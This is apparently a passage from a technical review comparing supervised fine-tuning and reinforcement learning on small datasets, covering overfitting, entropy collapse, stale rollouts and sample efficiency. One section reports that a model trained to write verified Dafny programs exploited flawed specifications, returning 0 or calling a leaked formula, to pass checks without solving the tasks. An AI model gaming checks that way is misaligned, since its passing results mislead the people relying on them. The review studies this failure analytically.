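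The reward gave RL information that SFT lacked. The model writes the edges of a box as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. If the correct edge is at 500, the SFT loss gives no credit for putting probability on 499 rather than 299, because it has no measure of distance. The RL reward includes the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, so a near miss earns more than a bad one. It also includes a term for confidence $c$, which the model states for each box:

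$$r_{\text{conf}} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the box matches an object,} \\ 1-c & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

A matching box with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9, while a false one with the same confidence gets 0.1. Since mAP depends on overlap and on how the model ranks its boxes by confidence, the RL reward was close to the test metric. This is a real advantage of RL, because anyone with labelled boxes can compute such a reward. However, the detection results can't separate this advantage from resistance to overfitting.

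RL's lead doesn't depend on finely tuned reward settings. With eight images per category, Liu and colleagues varied the overlap needed for a match and the weights of the reward's parts. RL scored between 43.6 and 47.4, compared with 30.2 for SFT. The main results use the best of these settings, and *Visual-RFT++* reports no similar search over settings for SFT, so the published lead of 17 points may be a few points too high.

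RL's lead over SFT narrows with larger models and, on one dataset, with more images. With four images per category, RL added 11.3 points to the 7-billion-parameter model's score, about half of what it added to the smaller model's. On a set of anime monsters, which probably resemble little in the model's training data, RL beat SFT by 61.8 to 26.8 with four images per category. With sixteen, SFT rose to 51.3 and RL only to 63.4.

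In the grounding test, SFT on 239 images slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score, while RL raised it by 3.5 points. RL also beat SFT on object categories absent from the training data, scoring 27.9 against 16.7 with the smaller model and 32.3 against 26.9 with the larger.

### Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA catches up

Zhu and colleagues returned to the four classification datasets, this time with four images per class. This gave them 148 training images for pets, about 400 each for flowers and aircraft, and 784 for cars. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA for both methods. They also tested the untrained model with two prompts, one asking for only the answer and the other asking for reasoning first. All scores below are percentages.

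| Dataset | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, reasoning first | SFT, full | SFT, LoRA | SFT on explanations, LoRA | RL, full | RL, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 47.5 | 45.9 | 67.9 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Flowers | 55.7 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 71.4 | 74.1 |
| Cars | 82.6 | 56.8 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 52.3 | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Pets | 56.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 86.0 |
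| Average | 60.5 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 80.2 | 72.0 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

LoRA barely changed the RL result but raised the SFT result by almost 25 points. With LoRA, SFT beat RL by 0.7 to 2.7 points on aircraft, flowers and pets. RL had the higher average only because it won by almost 16 points on cars. These differences come from single runs, and the small ones could easily reverse in a repeat, so it is safest to treat the methods as tied on the first three datasets and RL as the clear winner on cars.

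Switching to LoRA may not account for the whole improvement in SFT. The full SFT scores match those in *Visual-RFT* on every dataset, so they were probably copied from that paper. The learning rate used to get them is unknown, and a high one could have caused much of the poor performance. Either way, the 26-point gap in the original comparison seems to reflect a poor SFT run more than a limit of SFT.

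Heavy repetition did not ruin SFT here either. With the study's batch size of 64, 200 steps would make up to 86 passes over the 148 pet images, yet SFT with LoRA still scored 87.6% on new pictures. This result may not carry over to long written solutions, because a class name is only a few tokens long and contains little incidental wording to memorize.

How much either method appears to add depends on the prompt used for the untrained model. On cars, that model scored 82.6% when it answered directly and 56.8% when it reasoned first. *Visual-RFT* uses the reasoning prompt for its baseline, so much of RL's apparent gain on cars comes from overcoming a prompt that suits the task badly. On pets, the untrained model did better when it reasoned first. With the better prompt for each dataset, it would average about 63%. Against that baseline, RL with one image per class gained 17 points rather than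 24, and full SFT with sixteen images per class gained almost nothing.

To test whether SFT had suffered because its targets lacked reasoning, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each training image with its correct label and had it write a short explanation justifying the label. Training on these explanations lowered the SFT average from 80.2% to 72.0%, almost entirely because of a drop on cars. RL scored about the same with either prompt on aircraft and cars, the two datasets where the team compared them. The reasoning also became shorter as RL training went on. RL's success on cars therefore doesn't come from learning to reason at length.

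Part of the difference may come from the scoring. In this study, an answer counts as correct if it contains the true label or the true label contains it. For a picture labelled "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", the answer "Dodge Dakota" is correct, but a full name with the wrong year is not. SFT teaches the model to write the full label, including details it may get wrong. This would explain why SFT can lower accuracy on cars even when the model recognizes them as well as before, though nobody has tested it. The scoring might also help explain why an untrained Qwen model outscored trained CLIP methods on aircraft.

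Zhu and colleagues also built a stronger version of RL, which averaged 86.5% and beat SFT with LoRA on all four datasets. It rewards short reasoning and gives partial credit for answers that are close in meaning to the label. A 7-billion-parameter model awards some of that credit, so this version had help that SFT didn't get. They also compared LoRA adapters of different sizes for RL but report no such comparison for SFT. RL's accuracy on flowers ranged from 64.6% with the smallest adapter to 75.6% with the largest, a difference far larger than the gap between the methods on that dataset.

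### About a thousand physics problems

In the image studies, SFT mostly trained on answers without reasoning, whereas Woodward and colleagues gave it full reasoning traces. On the easy problems, SFT beat RL when the traces came from one teacher, but lost when they came from either of the other two or from a mixture of all three. SFT trained on the mixture scored 50.4%.

The teacher whose traces produced the best student was the weakest of the three at solving the problems. The team suggests that its traces were closest in length and style to the student's own writing, with frequent checking and backtracking. If so, SFT did best when its targets looked most like the student's own answers, which are what RL trains on.

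Training on easy synthetic problems with either method improved accuracy on a harder, medium set. The model solved 26.7% of the medium problems before training, 45.4% after SFT, and 43.2% after RL. Oddly, SFT on the medium problems themselves raised accuracy to only 40.0%.

RL did better than SFT on problems adapted from human sources. On textbook and lecture-note problems, RL raised accuracy from 8.8% to 14.4%, while SFT raised it to 10.1%. On TPBench, a private set of theoretical physics problems written by people, RL raised accuracy from 25.7% to 31.4%, and SFT raised it to 29.0%.

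RL's leads on the textbook and research-paper problems are better supported than SFT's lead on the easy set. The team sampled 100 answers to every problem and estimated how much each score would vary with a new sample of answers. SFT's lead on the easy set is about twice the combined uncertainty of the two scores. RL's lead is around six times the uncertainty on the textbook problems and on the research-paper problems, but only slightly larger than the uncertainty on TPBench. These estimates leave out variation between training runs and in the choice of test problems. The choice of problems matters most for the easy set, which has only 80, compared with 480 from textbooks and lecture notes and 333 from research papers.

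On the easy set, SFT also did more than RL to increase the variety of problems the model could solve at least some of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts rose from 65.5% to 79.9% with SFT and to 71.5% with RL. On the research-paper problems, RL did better, raising that chance from 33.0% to 39.8%, while SFT left it almost unchanged at 32.2%.

Several choices in the comparison favoured one method or the other. SFT benefited from a search over teachers, because the team picked the best one using the same 80 problems used in the comparison. RL used a learning rate of 0.000001, one-twentieth of SFT's peak rate. High learning rates tend to damage a model's other abilities, so this may explain some of RL's better results on problems unlike the training set. The SFT model in the comparison also wasn't the strongest one outside the training domain. SFT models trained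 on the medium problems, or on all three difficulty levels together, gained more on the human-written benchmarks, although they trained on different or additional problems.

The RL run was also at a disadvantage because the team chose its checkpoint using flawed problems. After the run, the team discovered that the notes on conventions in some problem statements revealed too much of the solution method. Correcting these notes lowered the RL model's validation score from about 60% to 54%. A different checkpoint might have scored better on the corrected problems.

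### Where reinforcement learning gains little

RL can also fail to improve a model. Before settling on their 7-billion-parameter model, Woodward and colleagues tried RL on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller reasoning model, and had difficulty getting it above its starting performance. They suspect that Alibaba had already optimized the model so thoroughly that it could not specialize without losing general reasoning ability.

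RL also has trouble when the model rarely succeeds early in training. On the hardest synthetic set, the untrained model solved 0.3% of problems per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, about nine in ten groups of 32 answers would contain no correct one, leaving RL very little to learn from. SFT can in principle avoid this limitation by training on solutions that the model could never have found, but it did no better here. The model stayed near zero on the hard problems after SFT on correct traces for them, and after every other form of SFT that the team tried.

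Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* compares structured-output tasks of controlled difficulty and concludes that room for improvement after SFT is not enough by itself to make GRPO worthwhile.

The clearest evidence against RL on small datasets comes from grade-school mathematics. ReFT, a 2024 method, starts with SFT and then applies PPO to the same problems. A 2024 study with only 800 training problems found that ReFT was unstable and needed a lot of data. PPO, unlike GRPO, has to train a second network to estimate the baseline, so the result may reflect problems with PPO more than problems with RL in general.

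### Compute, repeated runs and training length

None of these studies gives SFT and RL equal conditions in every respect. The table summarizes the main differences.

| Study | What SFT imitated | Tuning of SFT | Repeated runs of the comparison | Scores during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | bare labels | learning rate and tuning not reported | none reported | final scores in 2025, curves for both methods in 2026 |
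| Zhu and colleagues | bare labels, or labels with explanations | LoRA and two kinds of target | none, fixed seeds | RL only |
| Woodward and colleagues | full reasoning traces | four trace sources, 5 and 10 epochs | none reported | both methods, in separate plots |

*Visual-RFT++* includes one test with three random seeds, in which scores had a standard deviation of about one point. But that test compares two reward designs for models that use tools, rather than SFT and RL.

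RL used far more computation in every case, though none of the studies measures the difference directly. In the classification experiments by Zhu and colleagues, RL sampled eight answers of up to 256 tokens each for every image, or up to 2,048 tokens in total, while SFT on bare labels trained on a name a few tokens long, so the same number of steps took far more computation with RL. In the physics experiment, the RL model generated about 280,000 answers. The teacher behind the best SFT model generated about 5,000, and each SFT run then took between one and five hours on four GPUs. Someone with a fixed computing budget could use the difference to try many more SFT settings. Judging from the effects of LoRA and the choice of teacher, that might help more than switching to RL.

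Only two of the studies track both methods as training lengthens. Woodward and colleagues measured accuracy on the easy physics problems. RL improved steeply over the first 1,000 steps, then more slowly until its best checkpoint, at roughly nine epochs. SFT improved throughout its five epochs. Up to those points, neither method had begun to lose accuracy on the kind of problems it was trained on.

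Liu and colleagues provide the only side-by-side plot of the two methods. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model on two images of each kind of flower, 204 in total, and tested it at intervals on new flowers and on pets. On flowers, both methods improved with more steps and then levelled off, with RL well ahead. Repeating the same 204 images did not cause SFT accuracy to fall late in training. On pets, SFT accuracy dropped sharply to well below the untrained model's, while the RL model could still tell the breeds apart. In this experiment, longer SFT damaged a related skill while improving accuracy on the trained task, so testing only on flowers would not have revealed the problem.

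## When does reinforcement learning overfit or collapse on a small dataset?

RL can often reuse the same data many times before it overfits. The clearest measurement so far comes from *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which found no significant loss in performance from using each mathematics problem up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100. Other runs have collapsed much sooner, often for reasons that have little to do with memorizing the data.

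### Twenty-five passes or a hundred

To isolate the effect of repetition, Tan and colleagues fixed the total amount of training and varied how much of it was repeated. Comparing a short run with a long one wouldn't isolate it, because the long run also makes more updates. With a total of 50,000 problem presentations, for example, one run could use 50,000 problems once each, another 2,000 problems 25 times each, and a third 500 problems 100 times each. The team drew each smaller set separately from the full collection, preserved the collection's spread of difficulty, and ordered the problems from easy to hard on every pass. All runs used GRPO on Qwen2.5 models.

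The study's "test loss" is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, not the log-probability loss used in SFT studies. It is therefore more comparable to the judged task scores of O'Neill and colleagues, which held up through eight epochs of SFT, the longest training they tried. Tan and colleagues ran no SFT for comparison.

The result has other limits. A set that the model sees 100 times is also a quarter the size of one it sees 25 times, so the overfitting could come from lack of variety as much as from repetition. Small drops in score would also be hard to detect, because repeats of the same Qwen run in the study's main experiments had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. All the training problems were mathematical. In the main experiments, RL on mathematics hardly changed scores on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic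 puzzles.

Wang and colleagues trained on a single problem for far more than 100 passes, and test scores did not fall. The two results are compatible if this training mostly taught the model to finish its answers properly, for which one problem is enough, while further progress in mathematics needs more varied problems. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Easy and mixed sets of 100 to 500 problems

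In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) studied datasets small enough for a team to write by hand. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and LoRA on three kinds of computer-generated problem. In counting problems, the model has to find, for example, how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by both 2 and 3. In graph problems, it has to find a property of a network, such as its largest set of unconnected points. In spatial problems, it has to work out where objects end up after a series of moves and turns.

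The team measured difficulty by having ten other models try each problem. They called a problem "easy" if at least two thirds of those models solved it. The "mixed" sets and the test sets each contained roughly equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training set | Counting | Graphs | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| 100 easy | 21.9 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
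| 200 easy | 40.0 | 32.9 | 56.7 |
| 500 easy | 44.2 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| 100 mixed | 44.2 | 29.1 | 56.6 |
| 200 mixed | 43.4 | 32.7 | 54.3 |
| 500 mixed | 35.5 | 34.0 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 spatial problems roughly doubled accuracy, so RL can learn a lot from a small set. The paper claims up to fivefold sample efficiency because 100 mixed counting problems matched 500 easy ones, but this is the most favourable comparison in its table. On spatial problems, 200 easy examples did as well as 100 mixed ones, and on graphs the easy sets did better at every size. Even on counting, 200 easy problems came within about four points of 100 mixed ones, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points because there were only 200 test problems. The paper's text also gives accuracies for the mixed counting runs that are 4 to 7 points higher than those in its table. Each configuration ran only once.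 The study also has no SFT runs, so it doesn't show whether SFT would have done better or worse with so few problems.

Only the run on 100 easy counting problems left the model clearly worse than before training. Its validation reward peaked at 0.89 at step 150 and fell to 0.59 by step 300. Over the same period, the size of the gradient spiked to more than 850 times its normal level. The model still formatted its answers correctly but got more of them wrong. Repetition alone can't explain the collapse, because the run on 100 mixed problems repeated its data just as often and stayed stable. Bauer and colleagues suggest that varied difficulty can stabilize training as extra examples do. Because there was only one run of each kind, the collapse could also be due to chance.

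Training on 500 mixed counting problems gave 35.5%, down from 44.2% with 100, but the model was not overfitting. Every counting run lasted 300 steps, so the model practised each problem a fifth as often in the larger set. Validation reward was still rising when that run stopped, so it probably needed more training.

### What each failure looks like in the training curves

RL runs on small datasets fail in several ways, and a plot of training reward alone is often not enough to distinguish them. The table lists the usual signs of five failures, which can occur together.

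| Failure | Training reward | Held-out results | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | keeps rising | accuracy stalls or falls | the model fails when the numbers in a training problem change |
| Entropy collapse | levels off, sometimes at a high value | single-attempt accuracy may hold while success over many attempts falls | entropy near zero, and most groups have identical rewards |
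| Every rollout fails | stays near zero | accuracy barely changes | most groups produce no gradient |
| Flawed reward | rises | reward rises too, but an independent check shows less progress or none | short or formulaic answers that score well |
| Old rollouts reused too long | stalls or drops | accuracy stalls or drops | token probabilities far from their values at sampling |

The collapse on 100 easy counting problems doesn't clearly match any row of the table. The gradient spikes suggest unstable optimization, but Bauer and colleagues don't identify what caused the instability.

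### Rising reward without better test scores

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis by a different Tan, gives an example of overfitting over a dozen epochs. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. Training used 618 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise.

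| Point in the run | Training reward | Validation reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not measured | 0.022 | not measured |
| Step 430, epoch 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 | 0.013 |
| Step 500, epoch 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 | 0.212 |

After step 430, training and validation reward moved apart, the classic sign of overfitting, but validation reward fell by only 0.042. That drop could be chance, because the model attempted each of the 265 validation problems only once, which gives each validation score a standard error of about 0.03. The peak is also the highest of about 100 measurements, so some decline afterwards was likely. Training reward is noisy too, since each step uses only 16 problems. The safest reading is that the last 70 steps did not improve performance on new problems.

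*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes another case in which the training reward overstates what the model has learned, though test scores don't fall. The researchers trained two models with GRPO on puzzles that ask for a target number built from three or four given numbers. In a variant of this training, they paused every ten steps and used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components. They kept only the largest component, rescaled it to the size of the full change, and continued from there. The variant earned a much lower training reward than ordinary GRPO, but its test accuracy was only slightly lower.

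Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components mainly helped the model score well on its training problems, which they call implicit reward overfitting. However, discarding part of the weights every ten steps could itself lower the training reward. The discarded part also had some use. When the team extracted the largest component from a different RL-trained Qwen model, the model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4 to 73.2 and its instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6.

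RL also leaves traces of its training problems in a model's answers. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and counted the short fragments of mathematical notation that recurred in at least half of its answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. The increase on unseen problems was more than two thirds as large as the increase on training problems, so most of the change was a general narrowing of how the model writes, with some extra narrowing on the training problems.

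The extra part is large enough to help identify training data. Zhang and colleagues sample several answers to a problem and measure how closely the most similar ones match. Across eight models, this test averaged 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for the best test based on the probabilities of the problem's text. For four of the models, the unseen problems came from different sources, mostly contests, so differences in difficulty may have raised the score. But the score was similar for the other four, which the team trained on known data. A model trained with RL can evidently memorize something about a problem even without a fixed solution to copy, though it seems to memorize a habitual approach more than a text.

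### Fewer ways to reach an answer

A model can keep its single-attempt accuracy while losing alternative solutions. In the 20-epoch run from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20. Over the same period, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

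The paper's explanation starts from the formula for repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and a small increase in $p$ raises it at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k = 256$ and $p = 1/8$, the chance is already almost exactly 1 and the rate is almost 0. So once the model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, further training on that problem can hardly improve success over 256 attempts, but it still makes the model favour the solutions it already samples most. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts received 16.0% of the training weight at the start of the run and 64.3% by the end.

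The argument is slightly overstated, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% will occasionally produce one success in eight rollouts but has only a 92% chance of being solved in 256 attempts. Still, an experiment supports the main point. When the team updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, success over 256 attempts rose above the untrained model's level on two difficult benchmarks. During ordinary RL, the model also began to solve some problems that the untrained model never solved, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

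Stopping early preserves variety in the model's answers but lowers its single-attempt accuracy. In a version of RL that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping at 5 epochs instead of 20 raised the share of olympiad problems in OlympiadBench solved at least once in 256 attempts from 73.7% to 77.4%. The untrained model solved 78.5%. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 38.5% to 36.3%. Whether 20 epochs is too many therefore depends on how many attempts the user can sample and check.

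Entropy collapse is the extreme form of this narrowing. The entropy of the next-token probabilities is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, while a split of 99% and 1% gives 0.06. When entropy is near zero, the sampled answers to a problem are nearly identical, so GRPO has almost no differences between them to learn from, whether they are right or wrong. Some fall in entropy is expected during training, since a model that improves should become more certain. The fall is harmful when the model still fails many problems and no longer produces different answers to them.

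Loosening the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability doesn't necessarily keep a model's outputs varied. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lets the probability of rarely sampled tokens rise further before clipping stops the update, but Zhang and colleagues found that variety in wording, logic and meaning declined steadily under both DAPO and GRPO.

### Rewards that the model can satisfy too easily

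In the Dafny run, the model learned partly by exploiting flaws in its training problems. In a cowbell-packing task, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In a farm-area task, the specification included a helper function with the correct formula, and the model's program called it. The training code checked that the model hadn't altered the specification or switched off verification, but this couldn't catch these exploits because the verifier was correctly enforcing specifications that didn't express the intended task.

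These shortcuts make the rise in validation reward from 0.022 to 0.581 hard to interpret. The validation problems came from the same source as the training problems and had the same kinds of flaw, so looking for a ready-made formula would raise both rewards, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the shortcuts. Inspecting the answers can reveal them, and in the examples Tan logged, the verified programs were often very short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Tan logged only five validation problems at each checkpoint, so the thesis doesn't establish how much of the total reward came from shortcuts.

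Tan then had a language model rate every task in the benchmark on whether its specification was faithful, whether its solution was leaked, and how difficult it was. Of the 677 tasks from the source used in the original run, only 196 passed the filter, though it also removed tasks for being too easy. Such flaws are especially harmful in a small dataset because the model trains on each one repeatedly and has few sound problems to counteract what it learns from them, although a small dataset is also easier to check by hand.

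### When every attempt fails

Filtering made the Dafny reward more trustworthy but harder to earn. In a new run on 919 filtered problems, validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120. By step 150, validation reward had fallen to 0.097 and training reward had fallen from 0.197 to 0.090. Because both rewards fell, this was a collapse rather than ordinary overfitting.

Scarce rewards may have contributed. If each of $K$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, a GRPO group contains both successes and failures with probability

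$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With eight rollouts per problem, the chance of a mixed group is only 8% at $p = 0.01$, the same as for a problem that the model solves 99% of the time. At a 1% success rate, a batch of 16 problems would contain on average about one group from which the model could learn to verify a program. The reward for compiling adds more mixed groups, but from these the model learns to compile, not to verify. Only a small fraction of the problems in a dataset may therefore affect training at any moment.

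All-fail groups don't fully explain the collapse, because a group that produces no update can't by itself make the model forget what it has learned. More likely, they left each step dependent on a few informative groups, which makes updates erratic, and there was no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The thesis doesn't test this explanation.

More rollouts per problem can recover some of the missing signal. At a success rate of 1%, increasing the group from 8 to 32 raises the chance of getting both successes and failures in a group from 8% to 28%. Tan and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 in their mathematics study, and groups of 32 gave the lowest error for a given number of different problems. When computing power was limited, smaller groups did better because each update used less of it. Larger groups are a sensible choice when problems are scarce and computing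 power is not.

Whether unsolved problems provide a training signal also depends on the update rule. The experiment that trained only on unsolved problems gave each wrong answer a score of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, which pushed the model away from the answers it had just tried. This can help the model explore, but it doesn't show the model a correct solution.

Some attempts fail for practical reasons. In the graph experiments by Bauer and colleagues, outputs were limited to 2,048 tokens, and between 59% and 73% of them contained no answer that the grader could extract, many because they were cut off too early. As a result, many validation rewards were negative, especially with the mixed sets, whose graphs were larger. Training on more problems would not have fixed this, but a longer limit might have.

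A third Dafny run let the model read the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts at each problem. The share of validation problems it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. This run also used a much larger model, LoRA and a different reward, so its stability can't be attributed to the feedback alone. In the logged validation episodes, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt, so the model had learned little about repairing its mistakes.

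### Learning from old rollouts

Sampling new answers protects RL less when a run makes many updates from each batch. Reusing answers saves computation, because generating them is often the most compute-intensive part of training. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why wrong answers are the main danger when answers are reused.

If we treat a whole answer as a single choice with probability $p$, training to make a correct answer more likely pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$, as in SFT, so the push fades as the answer becomes certain. Training to make a wrong answer less likely pushes its logit down, also in proportion to $1-p$, so this push grows as the answer becomes rarer, with $1-p$ rising from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$.

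With fresh sampling, a wrong answer with probability 0.01 appears about once in 100 rollouts, so the average downward push on it is only about 0.01. But if the answer is in a stored batch, it gets nearly the full push every time training reuses that batch. Nothing limits how far its logit can fall, and because all answers share the same weights, the damage spreads to other answers. Training only on correct answers avoids this problem, which is one reason SFT rarely fails so abruptly.

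Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics with increasingly outdated rollouts. Accuracy fell substantially with plain REINFORCE. PPO was safer but stopped improving, because its clipping, which GRPO also uses, eventually leaves little to learn from an old batch.

Their own method multiplies the push on each wrong answer by its current probability divided by its probability at sampling, capped at 1. If a wrong answer had a probability of 0.5 at sampling and has since fallen to 0.01, the factor is 0.02 and the push nearly disappears. Correct answers keep their full weight. In the same experiment, accuracy kept improving even after the model had moved far from the one that wrote the answers. So it can be safe to repeat a few hundred prompts, but reusing a few hundred stored rollouts is safe only if the loss accounts for their age.

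### Agents trained from scratch overfit badly

Older work on RL in games and simulators is much less reassuring. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate any number of levels. The agent must avoid obstacles and reach a coin, which is the only reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 256 million time steps on training sets of different sizes, then tested them on new levels.

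| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 |

An agent trained on 100 levels learned them almost perfectly but failed a third of new levels. A better network raised success on new levels to 80.3% when trained on 500 levels, but made no difference with 100. In a maze game, the better network with added memory solved 92.1% of its 1,000 training mazes and 68.1% of new ones.

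Reinforcement learning can overfit when it trains on a single game level. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on one level of a version of the game Zelda scored close to the maximum on that level, but often scored below a random player on other levels.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated control tasks with different numbers of starting positions. In a simple ball-throwing task, five starting positions were enough for the agent to hit new targets. When the team added four decoy boxes, agents still overfitted with 100 starting positions. With only one starting position, performance on new positions improved slightly before declining as training continued. They also randomized the rewards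 in parts of the throwing task. Agents with one starting position easily learned the meaningless rewards, while agents with 100 mostly learned the real task.

The CoinRun agents memorized their levels even though they played new episodes throughout training and got at most one reward per episode, for reaching the coin. Fresh samples and a simple reward therefore can't be enough to prevent overfitting, which weakens two of the proposed explanations for RL's stability in language models.

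In CoinRun, making the agent's behaviour more random, either by forcing occasional random actions or by adding an entropy bonus, improved success on new levels more than standard remedies from supervised learning, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The entropy bonus also prolonged improvement in the language-model runs on one problem, so some of what helped in CoinRun may carry over to language models.

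The most obvious remaining difference is pretraining. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights and has to learn from its few levels what an obstacle looks like and how to jump over it. If a particular background happens to appear at the right moment to jump, the agent has no earlier experience with which to rule it out as irrelevant. A pretrained language model can already read a problem and can often solve it on some attempts. RL can improve its score by making an existing method more reliable, which is a much smaller change and leaves less need to rely on accidental details.

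The amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. An agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, judging by the two million levels that the agent with unlimited data saw. Wang and colleagues drew more than a million rollouts from one mathematics problem, yet test scores held up. But the tasks also differ in many other ways, and none of these studies trains the same agent with and without pretraining.

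If pretraining is the main protection against overfitting, RL should overfit sooner on skills the starting model lacks. The Dafny results are consistent with this, since the model almost never succeeded at first, but flawed specifications and scarce rewards complicate the comparison. A cleaner test would use an invented task with a reliable grader and vary how much related material the model saw in pretraining, while keeping the small RL dataset the same.

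## When does repeating a small dataset help supervised fine-tuning?

Repetition can help SFT a great deal when the targets are long reasoning traces and the model already has most of the ability the traces draw on. The strongest evidence comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues. An Olmo3-7B model trained for 128 epochs on 400 traces scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, than one trained for a single epoch on 51,200 traces. The better model was also more overfitted by the usual measure, since validation loss kept rising with more epochs.

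### Four hundred traces or fifty thousand

To separate repetition from the length of training, Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of weight updates and varied the number of distinct examples. With a batch size of one, 51,200 updates could mean one epoch on 51,200 examples, 16 epochs on 3,200, or 128 epochs on 400. The examples came from Olmo 3's SFT data and included reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens on mathematics, programming, following instructions and general conversation. Every run started from a base model, which has had pretraining but no instruction training.

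The table gives average percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, with token accuracy in brackets. Token accuracy is the percentage of training tokens that the model ranks as most likely.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
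| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

Most of the gain came within 16 epochs. After that, Olmo stayed level, Qwen3-8B slipped, and Qwen3-4B, which had peaked at 8 epochs, lost more than half its score. Heavy repetition can therefore still do harm here, although even Qwen3-4B scored higher in its 128-epoch run than in its single-epoch run. Because the number of updates was fixed, runs with more epochs also used fewer different examples, so the decline could come from the added repetition or the smaller set of examples.

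New examples still help if the model can repeat them too. In a second set of runs, Olmo trained on mathematics traces generated by Qwen3-8B. Sixteen epochs gave an average of 26.1% with 400 traces and 35.5% with 1,600. When the traces came from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the larger set made almost no difference (20.6% and 20.8%). A single epoch on 25,600 of the better traces gave only 13.3%, about half the average from 16 epochs on 400 traces, even though it used four times as many updates.

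As Kopiczko and colleagues note, two well-known recipes for small reasoning datasets already repeated the data, with s1 using 5 epochs and LIMO using 15, but developers of such models usually report the number of epochs without testing its effect.

### Token accuracy as a stopping rule

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest adding epochs until token accuracy on the training set is close to 100%, since the gains levelled off there in all three models. They measured this accuracy on 200 training examples. The rule needs no held-out data, which helps when a validation set would have only a handful of examples. Token accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of epochs and hardly at all on dataset size.

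The table above suggests stopping slightly earlier. Both Qwen models scored best at a token accuracy of 96% to 98% and then declined, while Olmo at 98.0% was within half a point of its best. Each row comes from a separate run that completed its own learning rate decay, so the table is a better guide to how many epochs to plan than to when to interrupt a run. A model stopped at the same token accuracy while its learning rate is still high might score differently. The team tested the rule only on long reasoning traces.

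### Most of the gain comes from finishing the answer

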